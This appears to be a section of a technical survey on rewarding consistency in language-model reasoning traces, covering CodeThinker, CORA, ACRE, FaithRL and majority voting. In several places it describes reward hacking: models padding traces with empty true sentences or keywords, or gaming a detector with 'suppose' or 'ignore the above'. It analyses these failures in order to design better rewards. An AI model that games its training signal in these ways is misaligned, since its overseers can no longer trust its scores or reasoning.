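For some tasks, a computer can work out the correct result of each step. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, do this for predicting the output of Python programs. Their method, CodeThinker, has the model divide the program into blocks and write down the value of every variable after each block. One example program uses a loop to add up the whole numbers from 0 to 999 and then doubles the total, so the variable *r* should be 499,500 after the loop and 999,000 after the doubling. The training program runs the code and compares the actual values with those the model wrote.

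A block earns credit only if it and every block before it match the real execution. With a correctly formatted trace, the process reward is

2 × (sum of the weights of the blocks before the first mismatch) / (sum of all the weights)

where blocks with more branching get more weight. The model can earn another 2 points for the right output, but only if every block matched. Suppose a program has three equally weighted blocks and the model gets the second one wrong. It earns 2 × 1/3 ≈ 0.67, even if the third block and the output are right. A trace with no mistakes earns 4.

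Qin and colleagues call this a consistency reward, but the agreement it measures is with the real execution and not between the model's own statements. This is a major advantage. If the model puts *r* at 499,000 after the loop and then answers 998,000, the trace contains no internal contradiction, and neither an NLI classifier nor the MAPO judge would have any reason to object. Execution finds the mistake at once. If each detector works as intended, three versions of the jar log show the difference:

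| Jar log | NLI on pairs of claims | Judge comparing trace with answer | Comparison with computed values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 boxes, later 15, answer 76 | Flagged | Passed | Flagged |
| 15 boxes throughout, answer 100 | Passed | Passed | Flagged |
| Trace ends at 76, answer 100 | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

CodeThinker raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an older open model, to 82.57% on three benchmarks. The best competing method, which rewards only the final output, reached 79.20%. The paper's headline improvement of 4.3% is relative, and the absolute difference is 3.37 percentage points.

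Only part of that comes from checking the intermediate values. CodeThinker also devotes some of its sampling to the partial traces that have matched best so far. Without this sampling, accuracy was 81.48%, and removing the process reward as well lowered it to 80.56%, so the process reward added about 0.9 points in this comparison.

The traces changed more, with the average share of blocks completed before the model's first mistake rising from 14.62% to 55.08%. Some of the rise may come from learning the required format, which the model practised on worked examples before reinforcement learning began. If the 55.08% and the 82.57% answer accuracy are averages over the same responses, at most about 55% of responses can have a flawless trace, so more than a quarter must have a right answer but a mistake in the trace. The reward withholds all credit for the output in such cases, and training with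 it made them rarer but did not eliminate them.

Checking reasoning by execution works only when a computer can calculate the task's states. It suits code, arithmetic, board games and agents whose environment keeps a structured record, but it can't check an argument about the causes of a war.

### Checking the detector by hand

Whichever detector a training program uses, someone should read a sample of the pairs it flags, perhaps 100, to see directly how many of the alarms are false. A random sample of all pairs would be almost useless, because if one pair in 19,900 is a real contradiction, a reader could go through hundreds without finding one. To estimate how many contradictions the detector misses, the experimenters can plant some in clean traces, as Prasad and colleagues did, and count how many it finds. Planted contradictions may be easier to spot than natural ones, so this test probably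 underestimates how many the detector misses.

Von Recum and colleagues provide a good example of a hand check, though for a simpler classifier. They used a language model to label sentences that express doubt, and compared its labels with the majority view of four people on 200 doubtful and 200 other sentences. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1, was 0.87. Agreement may be lower for contradictions, because deciding whether two claims from different parts of a long trace conflict is harder than recognising a phrase like "let me check".

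### Contradictions that deserve no penalty

Good reasoning is full of statements that contradict each other. A proof by contradiction assumes the opposite of what it sets out to prove. A careful solver tries a hypothesis and rejects it, or makes a slip and corrects it. Here is an invented trace that does two of these:

> *Question:* Can 46 jars fill boxes of 8 exactly, with none left over?
>
> 1. Suppose they fill *n* boxes exactly.
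> 2. Then 46 = 8*n*, so 46 is a multiple of 8.
> 3. 8 × 6 = 46.
> 4. No, 8 × 6 = 48, and 8 × 5 = 40.
> 5. So 46 is not a multiple of 8.
> 6. That conflicts with step 2, so the jars cannot fill the boxes exactly.
>
> *Answer:* No

A detector that compares every pair of steps would flag at least steps 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4. But the final argument is correct, and penalizing them would teach the model to avoid a standard method of proof.

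The remedy is to score only the claims that are still standing at the end. The detector goes through the trace in order and keeps a status for each claim:

- A claim that the model asserts is standing.
- A supposition, and whatever the model derives from it, holds only within that supposition. When the model drops the supposition, all of these claims fall with it.
- A claim that the model withdraws falls, along with anything that rests on it, unless the model derives it again in another way.

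At the end, the detector compares the standing claims with each other and with the final answer. In the example, step 4 removes step 3, and step 6 closes the supposition in steps 1 and 2. Steps 4, 5 and 6 remain, and they agree with each other and with the answer. If the model had added "7. Six full boxes hold 46 jars", that claim would contradict step 4, which still stands, and the penalty would apply.

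Tracking which claims depend on which also catches incomplete corrections. Suppose a model writes that the shop has 15 boxes and therefore 120 jars, then corrects itself to 12 boxes, but still answers that 100 jars remain. That answer depends on the withdrawn count of 15, so the detector should flag it, even though no two of the claims that still stand contradict each other.

This goes further than the rules of Wang and colleagues and of *AbductionBench*, which exempt only the corrected statement. It is also easier to game, because a model could avoid every penalty by prefacing its claims with "suppose" or by ending its trace with "ignore the above". To prevent this, the detector could accept a withdrawal only if it identifies the claim it replaces, and could require the final answer to follow from claims the model still asserts. Making these judgments takes a capable language model, and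 its mistakes add to those made in comparing statements for contradictions.

### Whether doubt and backtracking help

The exemption matters more if models need to contradict themselves to recover from mistakes. von Recum and colleagues tested recovery in nine open reasoning models with up to 32 billion parameters. They took traces that led to correct answers, altered each at a chosen point between 10% and 90% of the way through, and had the same model continue from there eight times. Some alterations were harmless, such as a paraphrase. Others inserted random characters, an unrelated Wikipedia passage, a false fact or a wrong step.

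The models usually recovered, the larger ones more reliably. In one case, the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying two-digit numbers by 9. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B continued with "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the equation in the problem. A contradiction detector would penalise this recovery unless it exempted corrections.

The researchers then counted the sentences that expressed doubt. These made up about 15% of sentences in unaltered traces. The share jumped after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that went on to reach the right answer.

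Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. When another model rewrote the trace up to that point in a smoother style, the share of doubtful sentences fell to 6.8% in the rewritten part and was 7.6% in the continuation. This seemingly harmless change also caused the most consistent loss of accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues take this as evidence that expressions of doubt help models recover. They may be right, but most of the models they compared also wrote traces about 60% shorter when only the first tenth was paraphrased, and the reduced reasoning alone could explain the loss.

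A more direct experiment on logic problems added the word "Wait" straight after each alteration. This raised the share of problems on which most continuations were right. When the alteration came early, the gain averaged 20.5 percentage points if the alteration was the opening of an unrelated train of thought, 3.0 points if it was a paraphrase, and only about 1 point if it was a wrong step or a false fact. Models already recovered from most planted mistakes, which left little room for improvement in those cases. The word seems to have been most useful for getting a model back to the question.

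*Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that models in the style of OpenAI's o1 tend to try many approaches without pursuing any far, and proposes a penalty during generation on tokens that introduce a new approach. One setting controls the penalty's strength and another controls how many tokens it lasts after a thought begins, so the model can still change approach later. *SmartSwitch* (2025) also treats switching as a useful way out of a dead end, and considers it a problem only when it happens too soon. In its tests on the MATH-500 problem set, premature switching was more common in wrong answers than in right ones. It was also more common on harder problems, so difficulty may account for some of the link with wrong answers.

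*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a third experiment, which collected 15 frequent reflection words, including "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm", from 32 runs of QwQ-32B on a mathematics competition and prevented the model from generating them. The paper claims better efficiency with "acceptable" performance, a weaker claim than unchanged accuracy.

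If most expressions of doubt in an ordinary trace are redundant and a few are essential, adding "Wait" can help even though removing it does little harm. Von Recum and colleagues damaged the traces first, which gave the models something to recover from. A model that can't write "Wait" may also still correct itself in other words. Neither result justifies penalizing the correction itself. Doing so in training would be riskier than the experiments above, because an operator can switch off a penalty that applies only during generation, whereas a model trained to avoid reversals may no longer make them when it needs to.

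## How a contradiction score becomes a training signal

Once a detector has scored a log, the experimenters can either lower the probability of the contradictory text directly or change the model's reward for it. This choice determines whether they can use old logs and how much reward the model gets for being wrong without contradicting itself.

### Training on stored text

The oldest method, unlikelihood training, needs no reward. Margaret Li and colleagues applied it to dialogue in 2020. It starts from replies already labelled as contradictory and makes the chatbot less likely to produce them. Ordinary training adds −log *p* to the loss for each token of a good reply, where *p* is the model's probability for that token. Unlikelihood training adds −log(1 − *p*) for each token of a contradictory reply. That term is 2.30 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.11 when *p* is 0.1, so training penalises most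 heavily the contradictions that the model is likely to write.

In *Mitigating Contradictions in Dialogue Based on Contrastive Learning* (2022), Li, Kong and colleagues argue that labelled contradictions cover too few kinds of conversation, so they generate bad examples instead. A small network adds noise to the chatbot's internal representation of a conversation, and receives a reward when an NLI classifier labels the resulting reply as contradicting what came before. The chatbot then learns to associate a good reply with the real conversation and not with the noisy version.

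After training, the share of replies that a separate detector labelled contradictory fell from 13.8% to 10.9% on ordinary conversations. On conversations chosen because a person had written a contradictory reply to them, it fell from 42.2% to 34.9%. The detector was wrong on about 8% of its own test pairs, so some of the remaining contradictions are probably false alarms. When three people compared replies in 50 conversations, they preferred the trained chatbot 25.3% of the time and the original 9.3%, and the rest were ties. These results don't measure errors, because small talk has no correct answers to check replies against.

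Stored logs can also supply preference pairs, each made of one response to prefer and one to avoid. Direct preference optimization, a common method for training on such pairs, raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. Huang and colleagues note that it needs no separate reward model. For contradictions, the safest pair is two responses that both reach the right answer, only one of which contradicts itself. In the jar problem, the log with 12 boxes throughout would be preferred over the log that switches to 15. Preferring a consistent wrong answer over a contradictory right one would train the model to make consistent errors. None of the experiments below uses pairs chosen for contradiction, so how well this works is an open question.

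### Terms, gates and single steps

Most recent experiments change the reward in reinforcement learning. The simplest way is to add a term. *Unveiling the Cognitive Compass* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on questions about people's emotions in images and videos. A language model judge checks each trace for contradictions, either within the trace or with the picture, sound or text. The consistency reward is 1 if the judge finds no contradictions and 0.1 if it finds any. It has the same weight as the reward for the right answer. Two smaller terms cover the format and the use of psychological vocabulary.

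Adding the consistency reward raised the average score by 2.5 points on recognising emotions, 3.0 on analysing them in context and 3.5 on reasoning about their causes. The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from self-consistency, because a single score covers both internal and external contradictions. An external contradiction is a factual mistake about the input, and penalising it gives the model information that comparing the trace with itself can't provide.

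The vocabulary term, which counts words such as "belief" and "intention", suggests that rewarding surface features is risky. Raising its weight from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the average score from 64.7 to 62.3. Luo and colleagues think the model had started to favour keywords over logic.

A gate is stricter than an added term, because it multiplies the whole reward by zero when a check fails. In *FrameThinker*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) use one to train a 7B model that answers questions about long videos by requesting frames. They first gave a bonus for certain actions in runs that ended with the right answer. But the model sometimes requested different frames from the ones it had chosen in its reasoning trace, and still received the bonus when its answer happened to be right. They therefore added a rule-based program that checks each run for redundant actions, illogical order, and mismatches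 between thought and action. Runs that fail get no reward, even when the answer is right.

The three designs reward the four outcomes quite differently. The table leaves out the smaller terms for format, vocabulary and actions.

| Outcome | Subtracted penalty, λ = 0.3 | Added term (emotion model) | Gate (FrameThinker) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and correct | 1 | 2.0 | 1 |
| Inconsistent and correct | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0 |
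| Consistent and wrong | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Inconsistent and wrong | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |

In the emotion model, a consistent wrong answer gets almost as much reward as a contradictory right one. The gate gives wrong answers no reward, whether or not they are consistent, so it can't push the model from contradictory errors towards consistent ones. A single false alarm also cancels the whole reward for a right answer. A gate therefore works better with checks that a program can make exactly, such as comparing two frame numbers, than with a fallible judge. He and colleagues report that their program improved accuracy too. But they also run it after training to stop illogical actions and let the model try again, so the reward may not account for all of the improvement.

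All of these designs give the whole log a single score. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (Nie, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents FaithRL, which rewards individual sentences. It trains small reasoning models to answer questions about a supplied passage. If the answer is wrong, every token of the response gets −1. If it is right, a checking model compares each sentence of the log with the passage, and the sentence gets +1 if the passage supports it and −1 if not. This measures faithfulness to the passage, not self-contradiction, but the two are related because if a consistent passage supports every sentence in a log, those sentences cannot contradict each other.

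An unsupported sentence in a reasoning trace can matter even when the answer is right. The researchers took traces with correct answers but unsupported statements and had GPT-5.2 write new questions about those statements. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% of the questions, and Qwen3-1.7B to 48.8%. These rates are probably too high, because the researchers generated five questions for each case and kept the one that caused the most errors.

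FaithRL also cuts the trace at its first unsupported sentence and has the model write a new ending from that point. If the original response gets a reward of *R* and the new one gets *R′*, the shared opening gets the average of the two. The ending of the higher-scoring response gets that average plus half the difference between the rewards, and the other ending gets the average minus half the difference. The update therefore concentrates on where the two responses diverge.

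The model soon learned to earn the sentence rewards by writing true sentences that added nothing. The researchers responded by deducting 0.2 from the reward for a sentence that closely resembles an earlier one, 0.4 for the next sentence that returns to the same point, and so on until the reward reaches zero. A separate penalty covers repeated phrases.

| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Answer accuracy (F1) | Answers the passage supports |
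|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 66.2% |
| GRPO, reward for the answer only | 38.7 | 77.3% |
| FaithRL without new endings | 54.3 | 67.2% |
| FaithRL | 62.3 | 79.8% |

Without the new endings, the sentence rewards improved accuracy but hardly changed how often the passage supported the answer. Identifying the bad sentence seems to have helped less on its own than when paired with a better continuation.

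On questions about news articles, FaithRL cut the share of unsupported sentences from 40.6% to 13.9% in the traces of wrong answers and from 21.0% to 7.5% in the traces of right ones. A reader would therefore see far fewer warning signs in a wrong response. Unsupported sentences still help to identify wrong answers, because their share was nearly twice as high in wrong responses as in right ones both before and after FaithRL.

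### Old logs and stale detectors

Unlikelihood training and preference pairs can use logs of any age, because they need only the text and a label. GRPO needs fresh attempts. It weights each attempt by a ratio, the probability of the text under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and typically limits the ratio's effect to between 0.8 and 1.2. This correction works for text that is a few updates old. With a log from a much earlier model, the ratio could easily be 5. A good attempt with that ratio drops out of the update, while a bad one counts five times, because the upper limit applies only to good attempts. The gate and the sentence rewards also need fresh attempts when GRPO applies them.

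Old logs can still train the detector, which then scores the fresh attempts. But the detector learns what contradictions look like in the text of the models that wrote those logs, and it can become less accurate as training changes the text it has to score. Worse, training reinforces whatever the detector scores highly. For example, if the detector has learned that traces ending with "therefore" and the final answer are usually consistent, the model can raise the score of any trace by adding such a sentence, without changing the reasoning above it.

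CORA, the method of Cao and colleagues, trains its detector on responses from early, middle and late in ordinary training, which should cover the normal drift in style. But none of those responses came from a model rewarded for consistency, and the detector stays frozen while the new model trains with that reward. A sensible precaution would be to have a stronger judge label a fresh sample from time to time, and to retrain the detector if the two start to disagree. Cao and colleagues judge the finished models with GPT-5 instead of their own detector. This would expose crude gaming of the detector, but not mistakes that the detector learned from GPT-5's labels.

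### ACRE: the same trace with the options shuffled

Huang and colleagues avoid a stale detector by having the model check its own traces. Their method, ACRE, trains a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 9,200 multiple-choice questions about images and videos. The model writes a trace and picks an option. The training program then shuffles the options, gives the model back the same trace, and asks it to pick again. If the trace supports an answer, the model should pick the same option under its new letter.

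The consistency reward has four cases and is added to the ordinary reward for the first answer. The table splits one case in two to show the totals, which count a right first answer as 1 and leave out the format and length terms.

| The two answers | Consistency reward | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Same option, right | 1 | 2 |
| Different options, first one right | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Different options, second one right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
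| Same option, wrong | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Different options, both wrong | 0 | 0 |

A right answer that changes after the shuffle lowers the model's reward by only 0.1. The larger effect is in the third row, where the model receives 0.9 for a trace that led to the right option on the second try. This credit could matter a lot, because sound reasoning doesn't always lead to a right answer. When Huang and colleagues tested an earlier model, Video-R1-7B, on the video benchmark MMVU, 18.4% of its responses had sound reasoning and a wrong answer, while only 2.5% had flawed reasoning and a right answer. In the models that Cao and colleagues trained, the answer was more reliable than the reasoning, so which to trust when they contradict each other depends on the model and the task.

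ACRE also gives a reward of 0.3 for a wrong answer that stays the same after the shuffle. This raised accuracy on MMVU from 64.3% to 65.6%, but increasing the reward to 0.5 lowered accuracy to 62.9%.

Plain GRPO made the traces and answers agree less often. A GPT-4o-mini judge found that they agreed in 85.2% of responses on the maths benchmark MathVista before reinforcement learning, 81.3% after GRPO and 87.5% after ACRE. On MMVU the figures were 82.3%, 79.7% and 82.8%. Human experts checked 50 MathVista responses from each model and found the same pattern (88%, 82% and 90%), though the drop from 88% to 82% amounts to three responses.

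| Benchmark | Accuracy with GRPO | Accuracy with ACRE |
|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| MMVU | 60.8% | 65.6% |
| TempCompass | 69.5% | 71.0% |
| MathVerse | 46.1% | 48.1% |
| MathVista | 70.4% | 71.5% |

The average gain was 2.2 points on the three video benchmarks and 1.5 on the two maths ones. The largest gain was on MMVU, but the researchers also used that benchmark to compare reward settings, so selection may account for some of it. When they raised the 0.9 to 1, making the consistency reward the same whether one or both answers were right, MMVU accuracy was still 64.5%. Most of the gain over GRPO on that benchmark therefore didn't depend on the extra 0.1 for agreeing on the right answer. Rewarding traces that lead to the right option on either try may matter more.

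The stability of answers under shuffling also rose, from 49.8% with GRPO to 74.6% with ACRE on MMVU, from 10.4% to 17.3% on TempCompass and from 25.6% to 29.6% on VideoMME. This is weaker evidence of better reasoning, because the reward directly optimizes stability under shuffling. The rates are so low partly because many traces end with a phrase like "thus the answer is (C)", and after the shuffle that letter belongs to a different option. A model could become more stable simply by ending its traces with the content of the option instead of its letter. That would be useful, but it wouldn't correct any mistakes earlier in the trace. For example, the jar log with its 15 boxes would earn the full reward if the model picked 76 both times.

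The second pass takes little compute because the model only generates an answer, not a new trace. In one comparison, it increased training time from 4.5 to 5.6 GPU hours.

### CORA: a reward from a trained classifier

CORA is the most thorough test so far of a reward for agreement between trace and answer. Cao and colleagues first trained four open models with ordinary GRPO on spatial questions, mathematics with diagrams, and visual puzzles. The models, all now old, were Qwen2-VL at 2B and 7B parameters and Qwen2.5-VL at 3B and 7B. Saved versions of these models produced about 719,000 usable responses, and GPT-5 labelled whether the trace and answer in each one reached the same conclusion. The researchers selected about 90,000 of these responses to train and test a small classifier built on ModernBERT.

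The classifier agreed with GPT-5 on 87.3% of the test responses, but agreement varied by subject, from 97.3% on puzzles to 89.2% on spatial questions and 81.0% on mathematics. In mathematics, it recognised 86.1% of the consistent responses but only 75.7% of the inconsistent ones. If 16 of every 100 maths responses were inconsistent, about the rate for the largest Qwen2.5-VL model on one maths benchmark, the classifier would flag 12 of those 16 and also about 12 of the 84 consistent ones, so about half of its flags would be wrong. CORA uses the classifier's probability as the reward instead of a yes-or-no flag, so borderline mistakes distort the reward less, but the signal is still noisy.

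#### Why CORA normalizes the two rewards separately

The obvious way to use the classifier's score is to add it to the answer reward and let GRPO normalize the sum, but this causes trouble when all the attempts at a problem are right. Suppose four correct attempts have consistency scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. They all get the same answer reward, so their advantages depend only on consistency. The mean score is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.30.

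| Consistency score | Advantage from summed rewards | Separate, β = 0.5 | Separate, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | +1.15 | +0.58 | +0.06 |
| 0.8 | +0.82 | +0.41 | +0.04 |
| 0.3 | −0.82 | −0.41 | −0.04 |
| 0.2 | −1.15 | −0.58 | −0.06 |

With summed rewards, the optimiser lowers the probability of two right answers about as strongly as it would lower that of wrong answers in a group that was half right. This happens even when the scores are close. Scores of 0.99, 0.98, 0.93 and 0.92 give exactly the same advantages, although the classifier rates all four responses as consistent.

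CORA instead calculates two advantages and adds them:

A = α × (task reward − its mean) / its standard deviation + β × (consistency reward − its mean) / its standard deviation

The task reward covers the answer and the format. When every attempt earns the same task reward, the first part is zero and β limits the second part. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, α was 1 throughout, and β was 0.5 for mathematics and puzzles and 0.05 for spatial questions.

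Cao and colleagues also vary the weight of the consistency reward over time. On spatial questions, the weight is zero for the first 200 steps, then starts at 0.3, halves every 40 steps, and is set to zero once it falls below 0.05. But the second part of the formula divides by the standard deviation of the weighted reward, so the weight cancels out, much as λ did in the group of wrong answers. Unless the code applies the weight after normalizing, the decay has almost no effect, and the consistency signal would run at full strength for about 100 steps and then stop.

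#### Results for all four models

The table shows the percentage-point changes in accuracy and inconsistency rate with CORA compared with ordinary GRPO. Each cell lists the change in accuracy first.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL-2B | Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench (spatial) | +0.27 / −5.33 | +0.57 / −0.92 | +0.46 / −1.32 | +0.49 / −0.72 |
| MathVision | −3.65 / +7.82 | +1.25 / −1.05 | +0.33 / −0.57 | +4.01 / −7.52 |
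| MathVista | +0.90 / −19.44 | −0.20 / −0.83 | +1.90 / +5.03 | +1.40 / −3.41 |
| PuzzleVQA | +12.25 / −0.10 | +4.95 / −25.18 | −1.10 / −8.65 | +0.50 / −12.92 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | −1.11 / +2.54 | −0.05 / −11.15 | +1.39 / −1.16 | +0.55 / −10.04 |

Inconsistency fell in 17 of the 20 comparisons, and accuracy rose in 15. The median change in accuracy was about half a point. Because the results table gives no ranges from repeated runs, many of the small differences could be due to chance. The smallest model did worst, with lower accuracy and more inconsistency on both MathVision and AlgoPuzzleVQA. Cao and colleagues suggest that small models write traces with too little content for a consistency reward to work.

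They also argue that lower inconsistency goes with higher accuracy, but the link is weak. The largest accuracy gain, from 51.1% to 63.4%, was by the smallest model on PuzzleVQA, where its inconsistency rate fell only from 100% to 99.9%. Resolving contradictions can't explain that gain, because almost none were resolved. For the 3B model, accuracy and inconsistency rose together on MathVista and fell together on PuzzleVQA.

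Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 4-point gain on MathVision may reflect a recovery from an unusually bad run with ordinary GRPO. In that run, the model scored 13.0%, well below the 19.0% of the 3B model from the same family. CORA raised its score to 17.0%.

#### Fewer contradictions, lower accuracy

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with the two rewards simply added together. Each cell gives accuracy first and the inconsistency rate second.

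| Benchmark | No consistency reward | CORA | Summed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 77.75% / 8.08% | 78.24% / 7.36% | 76.12% / 1.22% |
| MathVision | 12.99% / 15.80% | 17.00% / 8.28% | 14.08% / 10.60% |
| MathVista | 67.90% / 9.89% | 69.30% / 6.48% | 68.10% / 0.50% |
| PuzzleVQA | 76.10% / 16.29% | 76.60% / 3.37% | 75.30% / 0.55% |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 31.28% / 12.54% | 31.83% / 2.50% | 30.78% / 3.27% |

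Summing the rewards almost eliminated contradictions on three of the five benchmarks. However, accuracy was lower than CORA's on all five, and lower than with no consistency reward on three. Choosing between these models by their inconsistency rate on MathVista would favor the one at 0.50% over the one at 6.48%, even though it was 1.2 points less accurate.

Replacing the small classifier with GPT-4o-mini similarly reduced both inconsistency and accuracy. The researchers tried it in only one setting, training on spatial questions and testing on CVBench. The inconsistency rate was 5.95%, against 7.36% for CORA, but accuracy was 75.3%, below both CORA's 78.2% and the 77.75% of the model with no consistency reward. Consistent errors made up 22.1% of responses, compared with 19.0% for CORA. A larger model therefore isn't automatically a better source of reward. Cao and colleagues suspect that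 GPT-4o-mini's own knowledge of the subject affects its verdicts.

#### Where the contradictory responses went

For two benchmarks, Cao and colleagues report the shares of all four outcomes. Both columns for each benchmark are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Outcome | PuzzleVQA, GRPO | PuzzleVQA, CORA | MathVision, GRPO | MathVision, CORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and correct | 62.55% | 73.55% | 9.08% | 15.46% |
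| Consistent and wrong | 20.95% | 22.65% | 30.20% | 53.75% |
| Inconsistent and correct | 12.90% | 2.85% | 1.48% | 1.02% |
| Inconsistent and wrong | 3.60% | 0.95% | 59.24% | 29.77% |

On PuzzleVQA, the share of contradictory responses fell by 12.7 points, but total accuracy rose by only about 1 point, because 78% of the contradictory responses under GRPO already had the right answer. Making those correct responses consistent could improve their traces but not their answers. To raise accuracy, training had to leave more than 78% of all the contradictory responses with the right answer, a much higher threshold than the one half that applied to yes/no pairs.

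Contradictions also didn't indicate wrong answers on this benchmark. Consistent responses were right 75% of the time, slightly less often than contradictory ones. A reader checking answers therefore lost little when consistent errors grew from 85% to 96% of all errors. The change was mostly that right answers now had traces that agreed with them.

A reasoning trace can agree with the final answer and still contain a bad argument. One of the paper's examples, from CVBench, asks whether a traffic cone or a trailer is closer to the camera. The GRPO model reasons that the trailer is closer because the cone looks smaller, but then gives the correct answer, the cone. The CORA model also describes the cone as looking smaller, but uses the cone's "size and position" as evidence that it is closer. This removes the contradiction, but while the cone's position low in the picture is a fair reason to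 think it is closer, its smaller size isn't.

On MathVision, a contradiction was a strong sign of error. Under GRPO, only 2% of contradictory responses were correct, compared with 23% of consistent ones. With CORA, consistent and correct responses rose by 6.4 points, while consistent errors rose by 23.6 points. The model made fewer errors overall, but the share of errors in which the trace agreed with the answer rose from 34% under GRPO to 64% under CORA.

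These MathVision shares don't match the paper's main results. They imply inconsistency rates of 60.7% and 30.8%, compared with 15.80% and 8.28% in the main results, and the accuracy figures differ too. The PuzzleVQA shares are much closer. The mismatch may be because the four-way count includes responses with no extractable answer and the main results leave them out. If so, some of the new consistent errors may replace responses that previously ended without an answer. Training allowed only 512 tokens for a maths response, so some responses could well have been cut off. The size of the shift on MathVision is therefore uncertain.

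Even the PuzzleVQA shares show only net changes. The simplest reading is that 11.0 of the 12.7 points of contradictory responses became consistent and correct, and the other 1.7 became consistent errors. But the totals would be the same if CORA had also turned 5 points of consistent, correct responses into consistent errors and repaired another 5 points elsewhere. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would have to compare the two models question by question and count how many of the contradictory responses under GRPO have a right answer under CORA.

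## Agreement between samples, as an answer and as a reward

Checking a trace for contradictions takes a detector that can read it. Comparing final answers is simpler. A program asks the model the same question several times and counts how often each answer appears. Researchers use these counts in two ways and call both self-consistency. The first is majority voting, which Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022 and which doesn't change the model's weights. The second rewards the model during training for matching its own most common answer. This changes the weights and therefore the model's later answers.

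When agreement is used only to choose an answer, a three-to-two split among five samples still shows that the model was uncertain, which helps catch errors. A model fully trained to produce matching answers will give the same answer five times whether or not it is right, so the samples no longer provide that warning.

### When a vote improves the answer

Suppose a model answers a yes/no question correctly with probability *p*, and its samples are independent. For an odd number of samples *N*, the chance that the majority is right is

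P = Σ C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (N + 1)/2 to N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* samples are right. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives this formula and adds that the chance approaches 1 as *N* grows if *p* is above one half. With five samples and *p* = 0.6, the chances of three, four and five right answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to about 68%.

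| Samples | Majority right if p = 0.6 | Majority right if p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting amplifies whichever answer is already most likely. With more than two possible answers, the right one only needs to be more common than each of the others. If a model answers the jar problem with 76 in 40% of samples, and with 100 and 64 in 30% each, a vote over enough samples will almost always pick 76.

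The formula is too optimistic for a whole test, because a model that scores 60% overall doesn't have a 60% chance of answering every question correctly. Its samples use different random draws but come from the same weights and prompt, so they share the same misconceptions. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of being right on half of the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, which still averages 60%. If one sample is wrong, the next sample on that question is wrong 62.5% of the time, compared with 40% if errors were independent across the test. A majority vote of five samples is right on 99% of the first half and 16% of the second, or about 58% overall, which is slightly worse than the 60% from a single sample.

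### The part of the error that more samples can remove

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split a model's error on a question into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average behaviour, such as a tendency to pick one particular wrong option. Variance is the scatter of individual samples around that average. For a yes/no question, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the squared bias is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to 1 − p, which is the ordinary error rate. For the model in the last example:

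| | Questions at 90% | Questions at 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of one sample | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Squared bias | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Variance | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Error after a very large vote | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

Hägele and colleagues tested how combining samples affects bias and variance. They collected 320 samples from o4-mini for every question in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and averaged the model's stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same.

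A vote rounds the squared errors in the table to 0 and 1, whereas averaging would leave them at 0.01 and 0.49. The vote removes the variance on both kinds of question, but on the second kind it does so by giving the wrong answer every time, even though some of the individual samples were right.

The researchers call the variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". In the table it is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5%. The name can mislead, because a model with high error-incoherence changes its answer from sample to sample, but each trace may be free of contradictions.

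Hägele and colleagues measured this share in Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all now superseded, and found that it rose with the length of the reasoning. Harder questions explain part of this, since models reason longer about them. But even on the same question, the longer half of the samples varied more than the shorter half, at similar accuracy. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models had a lower share on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the share stayed level or rose with model size, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy.

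Long reasoning problems should therefore leave more error for additional samples to correct. How much of that error a vote can correct depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. If a model gives the right answer in 20% of samples, one particular wrong answer in 30%, and many different answers in the rest, its variance is high, but a vote over many samples will still pick the wrong answer. Voting also helps little when an agent's actions are irreversible, because the agent can't return to the same starting point and try again.

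### Training on the majority answer

Training on agreement turns the vote into a substitute for the answer key. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, describe the loop in its plainest form, which they call self-rewarded training:

1. Take a batch of problems without answers and have the current model attempt each one many times. They used 16 problems and 32 attempts per problem.
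2. Extract the final answers and find the most frequent one for each problem.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every attempt that reached that answer and 0 to the others.
4. Update the model once, then repeat with new problems and the updated model.

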